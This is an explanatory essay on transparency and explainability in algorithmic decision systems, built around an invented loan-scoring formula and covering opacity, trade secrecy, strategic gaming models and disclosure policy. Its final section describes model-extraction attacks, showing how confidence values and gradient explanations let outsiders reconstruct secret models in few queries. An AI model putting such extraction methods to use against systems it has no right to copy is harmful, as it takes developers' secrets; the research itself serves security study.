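# Transparency and explainability in black-box AI systems, and the interests to be balanced

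## What transparency and explainability mean, and whose interests they touch

Organisations use AI systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. Banks score loan applicants, ride-hailing platforms have used algorithms in closing drivers' accounts, and the Dutch state ran a system that searched for welfare fraud. The people affected usually cannot see how the system reached its result. Some systems are kept secret by their owners, some are open to inspection but too complicated for anyone to follow, and many are both secret and complicated. All of them are commonly called "black boxes", meaning that an outsider can observe their inputs and outputs but cannot see or cannot follow how they work.

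Policy debates offer transparency and explainability as remedies for the opacity of AI systems. Transparency means making information about a system available to someone. The information may be only that an organisation uses the system, or it may include the system's purpose, data, design, error rates and code. Explainability is the capacity to give a person understandable reasons for a system's output or general behaviour. The two are easy to confuse. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) reports that transparency was the most common principle in a count of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, and that the literature on transparency in AI is often about explainability. An organisation can provide either without the other, and a person who needs one may not be helped by the other.

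### One applicant, three lenders

Take an invented lender that scores loan applicants with a short formula:

score = 500 + 20 × (years of account history) − 60 × (missed payments)

The lender accepts anyone who scores 600 or more. An applicant with six years of history and one missed payment scores 500 + 120 − 60 = 560, so the lender refuses the loan. Without the missed payment, the same applicant would score 620 and be accepted. With the missed payment but eight years of history, the applicant would score 600, which is also enough.

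Suppose the lender publishes the formula and the cut-off. The applicant can redo the sum and check it. Anyone else can work out the lender's whole policy, because a score of 600 requires

years of history ≥ 5 + 3 × (missed payments)

or five years for a clean record and three more for every payment missed. A consumer group that finds three years too harsh can now argue about the number itself. Computer scientists call a model of this kind interpretable, meaning that it is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output. Once the lender has published it, the explanation comes free.

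Another lender uses the same formula but keeps it secret. It tells the applicant in a letter that it would have made the loan if they had missed no payment, or had eight years of history instead of six. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. The applicant can act on it by waiting two years, or by disputing the missed payment if the record is wrong. The lender has provided explainability but hardly any transparency, because the applicant does not know the weights or the cut-off, how the lender treats other people, or whether inputs that the letter left out also counted, and cannot check that the letter is true.

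A third lender has replaced the formula with a machine-learning model, a program that works out its own rules from past examples, in this case past loans. The model combines 250 inputs in so many ways that nobody can tell what any one of them does. The lender publishes all the code, which is a great deal of transparency, but an applicant who reads it still won't find a reason for the refusal. Even an expert may learn less from it than the lender seemed to promise. The system's behaviour arises from its training data together with its code, and unfair effects with that origin are, in Larsson and Heintz's words, "very likely to be unidentifiable from a review of the code". If the lender has published the program that trained the model, but not the numerical weights that the training produced, the expert cannot reproduce a single decision. With the weights, the expert could at least run the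 model on made-up applicants and observe the results, so publication can be useful even though it doesn't explain the decision.

To give reasons for such a model's decision, the lender needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the black box has produced its output. A counterfactual can serve as one if a program alters the inputs until the decision flips and then reports the change. So can a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. One can work out an attribution by hand with the short formula, but the shares depend on which applicant is used for comparison. Compared with an applicant who has ten years of history, no missed payments and a score of 700, the refused applicant is 140 points down, 80 for the shorter history and 60 for the missed payment. Compared with an applicant who has seven years of history, no missed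 payments and a score of 640, the refused applicant is 80 points down, 20 for history and 60 for the missed payment. Short history accounts for most of the gap in the first comparison and a quarter of it in the second, and both attributions are correct. The formula shows why they differ, but someone who receives only the shares cannot tell, which gives some force to critics' complaint that explanation is displacing disclosure.

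Besides being brief, counterfactuals have the advantage of resembling everyday explanations. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) draws on a review by Tim Miller of how people explain things to each other. People mostly ask why one thing happened instead of another. They pick out one or two causes from a very large number, care more about causes than probabilities, and explain things in conversation. The lender's letter resembles an everyday explanation because it contrasts refusal with acceptance and picks out two causes. It is a poor conversation, though, because the applicant cannot ask a follow-up question.

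The letter also doesn't justify the decision. Neither it nor the published formula gives a reason for deducting 60 points for a missed payment. If the lender had deducted 20, the refused applicant would have scored exactly 600. On justification, *Transparency you can trust* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) draws on Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who propose a right to "reasonable inferences". Before deciding, an organisation would have to show why it needs certain data, why it needs to draw the inference, and whether its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

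### Where opacity comes from

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine-learning systems, and Larsson and colleagues build on her scheme. The distinction matters here because each source needs a different remedy.

One cause of opacity is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The remedy is disclosure, though not necessarily to everybody. In a confidential review, only a court, a regulator or an expert bound by confidentiality sees the secret material and checks it on behalf of others. Larsson and colleagues treat such review as a serious option where an owner has a legitimate reason for secrecy, but they doubt the reviewers will have the resources. Under the draft of the EU's AI Act that they examined, each member state was expected to add between 1 and 25 full-time staff.

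Opacity can also come from a lack of technical literacy, since most people cannot read code. Education is the obvious remedy, but a plain-language explanation or a knowledgeable intermediary will often help sooner. Larsson and colleagues have some reason to be wary of literacy as a policy. It can leave individuals to educate themselves, keep up with the uses of AI and take action, while the organisations that run the systems escape scrutiny.

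The remaining source of opacity is the model itself. Burrell describes a mismatch between the mathematical procedures of machine learning and the way people make sense of things, which the systems' scale makes worse. Disclosure does not solve this problem, because a trained engineer with full access to the 250-input model still could not say why it refused a given applicant. The remedies are a post-hoc explanation or a simpler model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should always try for the simpler model when the stakes are high, though whether this would reduce accuracy is disputed.

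Organisations often apply the wrong remedy. A lender that publishes the code for a model with 250 inputs has disclosed it, but the model is still too complex to understand. Another lender keeps a two-line formula secret and sends out counterfactual letters to explain its decisions, when it could publish the formula and everyone would understand it. The three sources of opacity also occur together. Many lenders are deployers (organisations that use a system to make decisions) and have bought the system from its developer (the organisation that built it). The contract may bar such a lender from looking inside the model. Its loan officers could not read the code even if they had it, and the developer's own engineers may be unable to follow what the trained model does.

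### Wider and narrower definitions

Larsson, a scholar of technology and society, and Heintz, a computer scientist, think most discussion defines the subject too narrowly. Many critical researchers speak of "algorithmic transparency", but in computer science an algorithm is a finite, step-by-step description of how to solve a class of problems, which is seldom what people are worried about. Larsson and Heintz point to a report on algorithmic transparency that lists seven matters to address, only one of which is the algorithm. The others concern data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage.

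They prefer to speak of transparency "in AI", meaning transparency about the whole system as companies sell it and people live with it. To the technical work on explainability they add six further aspects:

- legal ownership of code and data, including trade secrets
- the risk of abuse, since too much openness in the wrong place can defeat the purpose of a system
- the literacy of users
- the words, symbols and metaphors in which an organisation describes a system, for instance in a user agreement
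- the trade in personal data, which obscures where the data came from
- the effect of personalised outcomes, which hide patterns from anyone who sees only a few of them.

The last two concern much more than the formula. The refused applicant may want to know who reported the missed payment and how many parties handled the record before it reached the lender, but the formula does not contain this information. Patterns are hard for applicants to detect because each sees only one decision. If the lender turned down applicants from one district at twice the rate of their neighbours, each of them could receive a true and helpful counterfactual explanation and still not learn of the disparity. A supervisory authority might also miss it if it could see only a few cases.

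Larsson and Heintz also examine the word "transparency" itself. English speakers, like many others, talk about knowing as if it were seeing, so "transparency" sounds good even when its purpose is unstated, while "black box" sounds bad. That favourable sound can mislead. They cite Matthew Crain, who studied American data brokers and found that transparency as a policy was hindered by the structure of the industry and at worst created an illusion of reform. Larsson and Heintz conclude that transparency in AI is best understood as a balancing of interests.

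The wide definition is useful as a checklist of what an organisation may have left out, but less useful as a measure. If a lender were open about its data sources but secretive about its weights, there would be no sensible way to say how transparent it is overall. A claim about transparency can be tested only if it specifies what information is disclosed and to whom.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s voluntary framework for managing AI risk, distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability. Transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability how the system made a decision, and interpretability why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. The chapter defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability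 as the meaning of the system's output in the context of what it was designed to do.

In the lender's case, what happened is that the system took in six years of history and one missed payment, returned 560, and the lender refused the application. The formula is how it happened. The reason why is that the missed payment and fairly short history left the applicant below the lender's minimum score. With a two-line formula, how and why are so similar that distinguishing them seems unnecessary. The distinction matters with the 250-input model, because the developer can describe the mechanism at length, from the loans in the training data to the way the model combines its inputs, and still be unable to tell the applicant why they were refused.

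Others use these terms differently from NIST. NIST uses "interpretability" for the meaning of an output, whereas most computer scientists call a model interpretable if a person can follow it. An explanation in the everyday sense covers both NIST's "how" and its "why". Felzmann and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency by timing. Prospective transparency means telling people beforehand how a system reaches decisions in general, and retrospective transparency means revealing how and why it reached a particular one. They therefore treat explanation as part of transparency. NIST has also changed its own definitions. Its draft taxonomy of October 2021 treated all three characteristics as matters of how people perceive a system: transparency was whether the output sufficed to evaluate compliance, explainability was whether people could easily understand the model's operations, and interpretability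 was whether the output helped them make a meaningful decision (NIST, 2021). The definitions may change again, since NIST released a draft successor to the framework for public comment in December 2026 (NIST, 2026).

NIST observes in the 2023 chapter that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure, fair or protective of privacy, but that it is difficult to find out whether an opaque system has those qualities. This holds under any of these vocabularies. The published formula could be a bad one, but publishing it gives other people a chance to notice.

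### Who needs what

A call for "more transparency" doesn't specify who should receive the information. Felzmann and colleagues use a list by Adrian Weller that includes developers, users, regulators, deployers and society in general. For decisions about people, the list should also distinguish the user from the affected person (someone about whom a system helps to make a decision), because they are often different people. A loan applicant, for example, may never see the system that the loan officer uses. Developers need explanations to find faults, and much of the research on explainability serves them and other specialists. Competitors also belong on the list because, although they have no claim to any information, they can read whatever is made public.

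| Audience | What they need | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Notice that a system plays a part, the main reasons for their own result, and a way to contest it | The missed payment and the eight-year mark, and where to dispute the record |
| Deployer | Enough from the developer to use the system properly: its purpose, its limits, its error rates | Which borrowers the developer trained the model on, and how often people who score 600 fail to repay |
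| Regulator | Documentation, and access deep enough to test the system and compare outcomes across people | Refusal rates by group, and a chance to run trial applications |
| Public | The fact that the system exists, what it is for, how well it works, and who answers for it | That the lender scores automatically, how many people it refuses, how often it is wrong |
| Competitor | Nothing to which they are entitled; what they would like is the design, the data and the weights | The 20, the 60 and the 600 |

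More detail does not always serve an audience better. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* lists information overload among the risks to affected people, because someone given very granular information may be unable to find the part that would help them contest the decision. A regulator has the opposite problem of too little detail. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026) covers credit decisions, and its headings include testing, performance monitoring, third-party risk, and documentation and auditability. Even a large number of counterfactual letters would give an examiner little of the information needed to assess these areas.

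### The interests at stake

Developers and deployers most readily raise their interest in commercial secrecy. A lender that has paid to find out which inputs predict loan default wants to keep rivals from copying its findings, and the law may protect them as a trade secret. Nannini summarises the test in three parts: the information is not generally known or accessible, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lender that published its formula on its website would fail this test, but one that restricted access to the formula and bound its staff to confidentiality could pass if the secrecy had commercial value.

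Transparency can affect privacy because models learn from records about people. Larsson and colleagues note that uncontrolled access to a system can put those records at risk. Here the records are about the lender's earlier borrowers, who have no part in the present applicant's dispute.

Gaming means changing what a system measures to get a better decision without deserving it. An applicant who borrows somebody else's long account history is gaming a credit score, while one who starts paying every bill on time is not. If enough people game the score, the lender can no longer use it to predict who will repay.

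Accountability requires that someone can find an error, correct it and answer for it. According to NIST, accountability depends on transparency, and people often need transparency to obtain redress. Secrecy that protects a legitimate business can also hide discrimination or other unlawful conduct.

Public trust matters both to organisations that want people to accept their systems and to the people who must decide whether to rely on them, but their interests differ. A lender that scores applicants wants them to trust the score, while the applicants want to know whether they should.

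## Models of disclosure: gaming and trade secrecy

Organisations usually defend a secret scoring system by arguing that people would game a published one or that rivals would copy it. Computer scientists, economists and legal scholars have modelled both problems. Most of the results weaken the case for secrecy, but they rest on assumptions about how much people can find out and how easily they can change what the system measures.

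### The basic model of gaming

Most work on gaming adapts a model from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which begins with an example from school admissions. Studies link the number of books in a home to a child's success at school, so a school might select pupils by counting books. Parents who heard of the rule could fill the attic with books that nobody reads, and the count would no longer predict success.

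In the model, the decision-maker first publishes a rule f, which gives every set of features x either +1 (accept) or −1 (refuse). A person with features x may then change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and chooses whichever x′ gives the highest value of

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Going from refusal to acceptance is a gain of 2, so a refused person changes their features only if reaching some acceptable x′ costs less than 2. The 2 only sets the scale. In general, people change their features when the gain exceeds the cost. The decision-maker anticipates this and wants its decisions to be right for people's original features.

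The refused applicant in the lender example scored 560, 40 points short of the cut-off. Suppose a loan is worth $250 to every applicant, and a broker charges $100 for each year of credit history borrowed from a stranger's older account. Two extra years cost $200 and raise the score to 600. The applicant buys them, and the lender lends to someone exactly as risky as before.

The lender can respond without hiding anything, by raising its published cut-off to 640. Nobody will buy a third year, because $300 is more than the loan is worth, so nobody will fake more than 40 points. Only applicants with honest scores of 600 or more will therefore reach the new cut-off, and the lender again accepts exactly the people it wanted. Hardt and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule of this kind when the cost of a move depends only on how far it takes a person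 up a single scale. For arbitrary costs, they prove that the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general method almost certainly does not exist.

Under this repair, someone with an honest score of 600 must spend $200 on borrowed history to get a loan they already deserved, and the lender refuses them if they don't have $200. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) distinguishes two measures of this harm. The "social burden" is the least effort a qualified person would need to make to be accepted, whether or not they make it, and the "cost of strategy" is the effort they actually make. The qualified applicant without $200 bears the burden but adds nothing to the cost of strategy, so a count of money spent on gaming would miss them.

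How much the lender loses by publishing depends on the input. A missed payment that a creditor has reported stays on the record whatever the applicant does, so the lender loses nothing by publishing its weight. But publishing the weight of account history could make it useless as a measure if applicants can cheaply borrow someone else's. Some changes, such as starting to pay every bill on time, make the applicant a better risk. Hardt and colleagues would still count it as an error to accept someone who became creditworthy only through such a change, because they judge each decision by the features a person started with. Their model therefore overstates the harm of publication wherever people can really improve.

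### What secrecy does to accuracy

Secrecy, according to Hardt and colleagues, is "not a robust solution", since details leak and outsiders can learn from the decisions themselves. (They also allow that in some cases a decision-maker may need it.) In Germany, volunteers collected data from the public to try to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit bureau SCHUFA. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, cite that effort and ask what happens when applicants respond to a guess, f̂, instead of the true rule f. They define the price of opacity as

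err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

or the lender's error rate when applicants are guessing minus its error rate when they know the rule. If the price is positive, the lender would decide more accurately by publishing.

Secrecy can backfire for the lender that raised its cut-off to 640. Suppose it keeps that number secret. An applicant with a score of 600 before any gaming asks around, concludes that 620 is enough, buys one year of history and is refused. The applicant was a good borrower, but the lender had set the cut-off on the assumption that good borrowers would know how far to raise their scores. Even a small error in guessing the cut-off can affect many people, because applicants who adjust their features tend to stop just past the score they think they need.

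Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose result changes in this way would have been accepted under the published rule. Some of them would not have deserved acceptance, so secrecy also corrects some errors. Suppose 10 of every 100 applicants lose their loans because they have to guess the rule, and the published rule gets 3 of every 100 wrong. At most 3 of the 10 can be undeserving, because accepting an undeserving applicant is an error. Secrecy then removes at most 3 errors and adds at least 7. In general, the price of opacity is positive whenever the share of people affected is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

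One simulation used 20,222 loan applications to the peer-to-peer lender Prosper to estimate how much error secrecy could add. Simulated applicants changed six features, such as card use and length of credit history, after seeing a sample of other people's results. With small samples, keeping the rule secret added about 9 percentage points of error and shut out roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have succeeded if it had been published. Secrecy still added about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 results. In a further simulation, applicants saw only the results of their contacts on Prosper's social network. One applicant with an acceptable record, who mostly knew people the lender had refused, misjudged the rule, changed their own features and lost the loan.

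The applicants' responses were simulated, and accuracy was measured against Prosper's own risk score rather than actual repayment. A more important limitation is that Ghalme and colleagues study secrecy in a firm that designs its rule for well-informed gaming and then hides it. A lender that kept the ordinary cut-off of 600 secret, and whose applicants changed nothing, would not make the mistakes this mismatch causes. In the Prosper data, the published, gaming-resistant rule was about as accurate as an ordinary rule applied to unaltered applications. Publishing therefore reduced the lender's accuracy little, but so would secrecy have done if it had stopped applicants from adjusting. Ghalme and colleagues also find cases in which the "price of opacity" is negative, meaning that the secret rule makes fewer errors than the published one.

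*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020, later published in *Management Science*) makes an assumption much more favorable to secrecy, that it completely prevents gaming of the input most open to it. In the model, a firm pays a fixed wage and wants to hire only talented applicants. It observes their education, which makes people more productive and is easier for talented people to acquire. It also observes a trait, such as wearing glasses, that correlates with talent but contributes nothing to the work. Anyone could acquire the trait at almost no cost, but under secrecy applicants don't know which trait counts. If the firm publishes its rule, everyone acquires the trait and it becomes useless for identifying talent.

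The firm can gain from publishing all the same. Take some invented numbers that fit the model's conditions:

- The wage is 10, and half of 100 applicants are talented.
- A talented worker produces 16 and any other worker 0, and education adds 4 to either.
- Education costs a talented applicant 6 and any other applicant 12.
- The trait is found in 80% of talented applicants and 20% of the rest.

Under secrecy, one stable outcome is that nobody studies and the firm hires everyone with the trait. Talented applicants already have an 80% chance of earning the wage of 10, so education could add at most 2 to their expected pay, at a cost of 6. The firm hires 40 talented people and 10 others, and its profit is 40 × 6 − 10 × 10 = 140. After publication the trait is worthless and the firm can hire only educated applicants. Talented applicants now study, because the wage exceeds their cost of 6, but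 the others do not, because their cost is 12. The firm hires the 50 talented applicants, who each produce 20, and its profit rises to 500.

The applicants do worse, with a talented applicant's average net gain falling from 8 to 4 and any other applicant's from 2 to 0. Wang and colleagues find this conflict between firm and applicants in most of the cases where the firm prefers publication, although under some conditions both sides prefer it. They also find that a firm may have more reason to publish when the trait predicts talent well, because talented people then neglect their education. These results depend on applicants still having something useful to compete on, so a lender whose remaining inputs were also easy to fake would not gain from publishing in this way.

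Secrecy can also lead to more mistakes when a decision-maker keeps revising its rule. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider applicants who know only past rules, much as students may know last year's cut-off scores. The applicants respond to a weighted average of those rules, in which each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Compared with full disclosure, the worst-case number of mistakes can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. Under other conditions, the factor grows with the number of different profiles that people can alter to look alike. These results assume that the decision-maker's method does not randomise and that some perfect rule exists. A decision-maker that already knew the perfect rule and never changed it would make no mistakes even if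 it kept the rule secret.

Some results from 2026 favour partial secrecy. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let the decision-maker choose both its rule and how much applicants can know about it. Applicants face a set of possible rules, with no probabilities attached. Full disclosure is not always the most accurate policy in this setting, but accuracy is the only goal, and applicants' wasted effort is not counted. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) concerns disclosure of a fairness constraint, meaning a limit on how differently a rule may treat groups. In experiments on synthetic and real data, partial disclosure did better than either full disclosure or full secrecy on fairness, welfare and accuracy. Applicants' beliefs provably converge on the true constraint in the paper's model, so it supports gradual disclosure more than lasting secrecy. Partial information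 can also affect groups differently, and *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) models groups that differ in how hard it is for them to change their features.

I don't expect a general theorem for or against disclosure. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) simulated ride-hailing with language models as the drivers and found that the effect of disclosure depended on how the platform assigned rides.

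### The economic case for trade secrecy

Rivals pose a different problem from applicants because they want the design itself. Suppose a lender spends $1 million finding out which inputs predict default, and the better predictions save it $300,000 a year. If rivals copy the formula at once, they benefit from the research without sharing its cost, which economists call free riding. Competition then passes the savings on to borrowers as cheaper loans, and the lender never recovers its money. A lender that foresaw this would not do the research. If secrecy prevents copying for four years, the lender saves $1.2 million, more than the research cost.

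By the same calculation, the argument does not justify secrecy in the tenth year. The lender still benefits from it, but the research would have been profitable without that extra year of secrecy. Meanwhile, rivals duplicate the work and nobody can build on it.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, explain how trade secret law usually limits this cost. Rivals may invent the same thing independently or take a product apart to see how it works. Both tend to take longer when the original invention was harder, so the length of protection roughly follows the size of the investment. A scoring system can break that link because its outputs are decisions about separate people, which rivals cannot easily collect, and the lender may be the only one with the repayment records they would need. If the lender gathered those records in the ordinary course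 of business, it could get very long protection for something that cost little to make.

Developers can also recover their costs through means such as patents, copyright and the advantage of being first to market. A government that commissions a system can pay for the research in the contract price. Cofone and Strandburg accept that secrecy is better justified when a developer sells a finished product to many customers. Even then, the market rewards good work only if buyers can recognise it, and buyers of decision systems often can't judge their quality even after using them. Secrecy then protects the sale of bad systems as well as good ones.

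This is convincing for systems that governments commission. It is less convincing for commercial lenders, because Cofone and Strandburg do not estimate how much research would stop under wider disclosure, and they concede that copyright does not prevent a rival from writing its own version of an algorithm. Secrecy also does harm beyond reducing competition. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) argues that property rights in algorithms can obstruct civil rights, because people who suspect discrimination cannot examine the system. Katyal saw little prospect of legislation at the time and proposed stronger protection for whistleblowers, along with codes of conduct and impact statements.

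### Decision-makers as agents of the public

The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg are mainly concerned with who decides that secrecy is justified. They start from the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose work is hard to check. For example, a homeowner cannot easily inspect a builder's wiring once it is covered with plaster. Here the public is the principal, and the agents are the organisations that design and use decision systems.

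That is easy to accept for a welfare office. For a private lender, Cofone and Strandburg point to discrimination and consumer protection laws, which oblige it to serve public purposes when it chooses its customers. The lender may fall short by skimping on the design, because the people it wrongly refuses bear most of the harm. It may fall short again by resisting disclosure, because that would reveal the skimping. Neither requires bad intentions, but both are reasons for courts and regulators not to take the lender's word about gaming or trade secrets.

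On gaming, they argue that a disclosure is a serious threat only if it meets four conditions:

- The system's measure is a loose enough stand-in for what the organisation really wants to know.
- The disclosure concerns something that people can change to get a better decision.
- The change is worth its cost to them.
- The change improves their result without making them more deserving of it.

Borrowed account history meets all four conditions, but paying on time fails the last. New York City's school admissions combine priority rules with random numbers, and officials have cited both gaming and trade secrecy as reasons for not disclosing the process to parents. Parents cannot change a random number, so concerns about gaming can apply only to the priority rules.

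Cofone and Strandburg would look first at a system's error profile, the rates at which it makes different kinds of mistake, to find out whether an organisation has designed it badly. They call an undeserved benefit a false positive and an undeserved refusal a false negative. Gaming creates false positives, but society should welcome it when an applicant uses disclosed information to get round a mistake in the system, because this turns a false negative into a correct acceptance.

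If both error rates are low for every group, they see little sign of a design problem. Trade secrecy then has its strongest justification, since good systems often take substantial investment. The risk of gaming is seldom a good reason for secrecy, because an accurate measure is usually hard to fake. In their example, few uncommitted people would volunteer ten hours a week for five years to prove their devotion when applying for a job at a charity, but almost anybody could volunteer for ten hours once. The exception is a measure that is accurate only by accident. Police who identify gang members by their visits to a hideout will lose that clue once the gang hears about it and moves.

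If both error rates are high, Cofone and Strandburg think extensive disclosure is usually appropriate, because there is little worth copying. Between these extremes, they consider whether one error rate is much higher than the other and whether errors differ between groups. A system with an overall error rate of 10% can be 97% accurate for one group and only 65% accurate for another, if the second group makes up a little over a fifth of the applicants.

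These warning signs would shift the burden of proof. Organisations that make important decisions would always have to disclose their error profile and their outcomes by group. A marked disparity or an unexplained imbalance would create a presumption that the design was flawed, which the organisation could rebut by giving a good reason. Criminal courts, for example, have a reason for their imbalance, because they deliberately accept more wrongful acquittals to reduce wrongful convictions. Without a good reason, the organisation would have to disclose more. An organisation that could not produce an error profile would fail the minimum standard, and regulators might ban its system.

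Further disclosure would not always go to everyone. Applied to a lender, the scheme looks roughly like this:

| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes and error rates by group | Everyone | Always |
| Purpose, data sources, intended uses and monitoring plans | Everyone | Ordinarily, since they rarely help gamers or copiers |
| Details of inputs that people cannot cheaply fake | Everyone | Unless rivals could use them to free-ride |
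| Code, full model and inputs that are easy to fake | An auditor, an expert agency or a court, under a duty of confidentiality | When publication would do real harm but somebody needs to check the design |

Confidential review creates its own principal-agent problem, because an auditor who depends on the lender for fees may not be thorough. Cofone and Strandburg offer no complete solution to this.

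### Is justified secrecy as narrow as they claim?

Cofone and Strandburg conclude that organisations can justify much less secrecy than people commonly assume. They are probably right about most pieces of information. A lender that refuses to publish its error rates or describe its data has no good argument that disclosure would let applicants game the system, and only a weak one that it would help competitors. But the information that could stay secret includes the weights and the cut-off, which an applicant may want most. Cofone and Strandburg also concede that for systems of middling quality, a secret, gameable measure is sometimes the best society can do, but they do not estimate how many real systems are in that position.

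Their argument that gaming hardly matters when a system already makes so many mistakes seems too quick, because publication could make a bad system much worse. A fraud filter might catch half of all fraudulent claims and wrongly stop many honest ones. Publishing its rule would bring the benefit they have in mind, helping honest claimants avoid false alarms, but it might also let nearly every fraudster through.

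Error profiles are also harder to obtain than the scheme suggests. A lender learns which of its borrowers default, but not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it cannot count its false negatives directly. Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating them from test data or by reviewing a sample of cases more closely, and relying on outcomes by group when estimates are unavailable.

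A disparity can also appear when the lender hasn't shirked. Suppose a lender can sort applicants only into strong ones, who have a 90% chance of repaying, and weak ones, who have a 40% chance, and that these figures are correct in every group. It lends only to the strong ones. In a group of 80 strong and 20 weak applicants, 72 + 8 = 80 would repay, and the lender refuses 8 of those 80, or 10%. In a group of 40 strong and 60 weak applicants, 36 + 24 = 60 would repay, and it refuses 24 of those 60, or 40%. The lender may still be at fault if better data would have identified those 24, so a presumption of fault is a sensible way to make it look for such data, but it would be a mistake to treat the disparity as proof.

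The formal models measure disclosure mainly by its effect on accuracy, profit or welfare, and assign no separate value to an applicant's ability to understand a refusal or correct a false record. Most also assume that people calculate well. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* cites work by Gonczarowski and colleagues in which people behaved differently when the same mechanism was described in different words. The paper adds that earlier theory did not treat a rule as a text that an agent can read and act on. An applicant who can give a published rule to an AI agent may find gaming the rule easier than the models assume.

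These costs are mostly assumptions. If borrowed history cost $1,000 a year, none of the lender's applicants would buy it and the lender could publish its formula safely. Hardt and colleagues used review spam from a Brazilian social network to test what happens when a decision-maker misjudges the costs. Their method still beat a standard classifier when they had the costs substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming. The modellers also had to assume how much outsiders can learn about a secret rule, but researchers can measure this by attacking real systems.

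## Attack experiments: what explanations reveal about models and people

To measure how much outsiders can learn about a secret model, computer scientists query a model, collect its answers and explanations, and try to rebuild it or find out whose records its developer trained it on. Explanations help with both, though some kinds help far more than others. Several of the most striking results depend on access that a refused loan applicant would never have.

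### Copying a model through its answers

Suppose the lender with the secret formula lets anyone enter an invented applicant and see the score. A rival enters someone with no history and no missed payments and gets 500. An applicant with one year of history and no missed payments scores 520, and one with no history and one missed payment scores 440. The rival now knows the whole formula except the cut-off: it starts at 500, adds 20 points for each year of history and subtracts 60 for each missed payment. A formula of this kind with 250 inputs would take 251 queries, one for the starting value and one for each input.

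If the lender answers only "accept" or "refuse", the rival has to search for the points where the answer changes. Suppose it knows that the mark for a clean record lies between 1 and 32 years. It can find the five-year mark in five queries by asking each time about the middle of the remaining range. It needs another five to find the eight-year mark for applicants with one missed payment, and more to check that a second missed payment adds another three years. Someone can game the score without knowing the 500, the 20 or the 60, which the rival never learns because doubling every number, including the cut-off, would produce the same decisions.

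This kind of copying worked on commercial services ten years ago. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, examined companies such as Amazon and BigML, which let customers train models on their own data and query them over the internet. Most of these services returned a confidence value with each answer. For logistic regression, a common scoring model, the confidence p is

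p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + β)))

where x is the list of inputs, w their weights and β the starting value. Rearranged, this becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

so every reply supplies one linear equation, and d + 1 replies are normally enough to solve for a model with d inputs. The attack copied one Amazon model in 650 queries and 70 seconds. Decision trees needed a different method, which copied a BigML tree trained on German credit records in 1,150 queries. That took about ten minutes, and at BigML's minimum rates the queries would have cost less than $6. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Without the confidence values, copying some kinds of model took up to 100 times as many queries.

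Tramèr and colleagues had trained the target models themselves, so they did not take anyone's secrets. Their results don't refute Cofone and Strandburg's point that rivals cannot easily collect a scoring system's decisions, because a bank doesn't normally let strangers query its model for a fraction of a cent per query. A developer that sells predictions to anyone has much less protection.

### How explanations speed up copying

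Some feature attributions report a model's sensitivity to each input, or how fast the output changes as that input changes. The list of these sensitivities is called the gradient. If the refused applicant's letter gave the score of 560 and sensitivities of +20 for history and −60 for missed payments, anyone could use the applicant's six years of history and one missed payment to calculate the formula's constant: 560 − 6 × 20 + 60 = 500. A single reply with its explanation is then enough to recover the formula, which took three replies before, and it would also be enough for a linear formula with 250 inputs.

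*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this to neural networks. The simplest kind it studied has one hidden layer of h units. Such a network divides all possible inputs into regions and behaves like a linear formula inside each. The gradient is constant within a region and jumps at the border, and the size and direction of the jump give the weights of one unit, up to a sign that a later step determines. The method finds the borders by binary search. It needs on the order of h log h gradients, regardless of the number of input features, d, whereas copying the network from its outputs alone takes on the order of d × h queries. With 250 features and 20 units, that is roughly 60 gradients compared with 5,000 queries, ignoring constant factors.

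They also tested image classifiers, which they copied by training a new network to match the original's answers and gradients. The saving was largest for simple models:

| Model copied | Queries with gradients | Queries without |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, handwritten digits | 1 | about 1,000 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| The same type of network, colour photographs | 100 | 10,000 |
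| Two larger networks, colour photographs | about a tenth as many | – |

Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do to make them easier to read, made practically no difference. Copying larger networks can still take millions of queries. A later attack called MEGEX, which starts without any data, needed 2.5 million queries to reach 81% accuracy on the photographs, while the same approach without gradients needed 20 million. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attack studies, cites MEGEX as evidence that raw gradients greatly reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model, but not that every service offering them can be copied with few queries.

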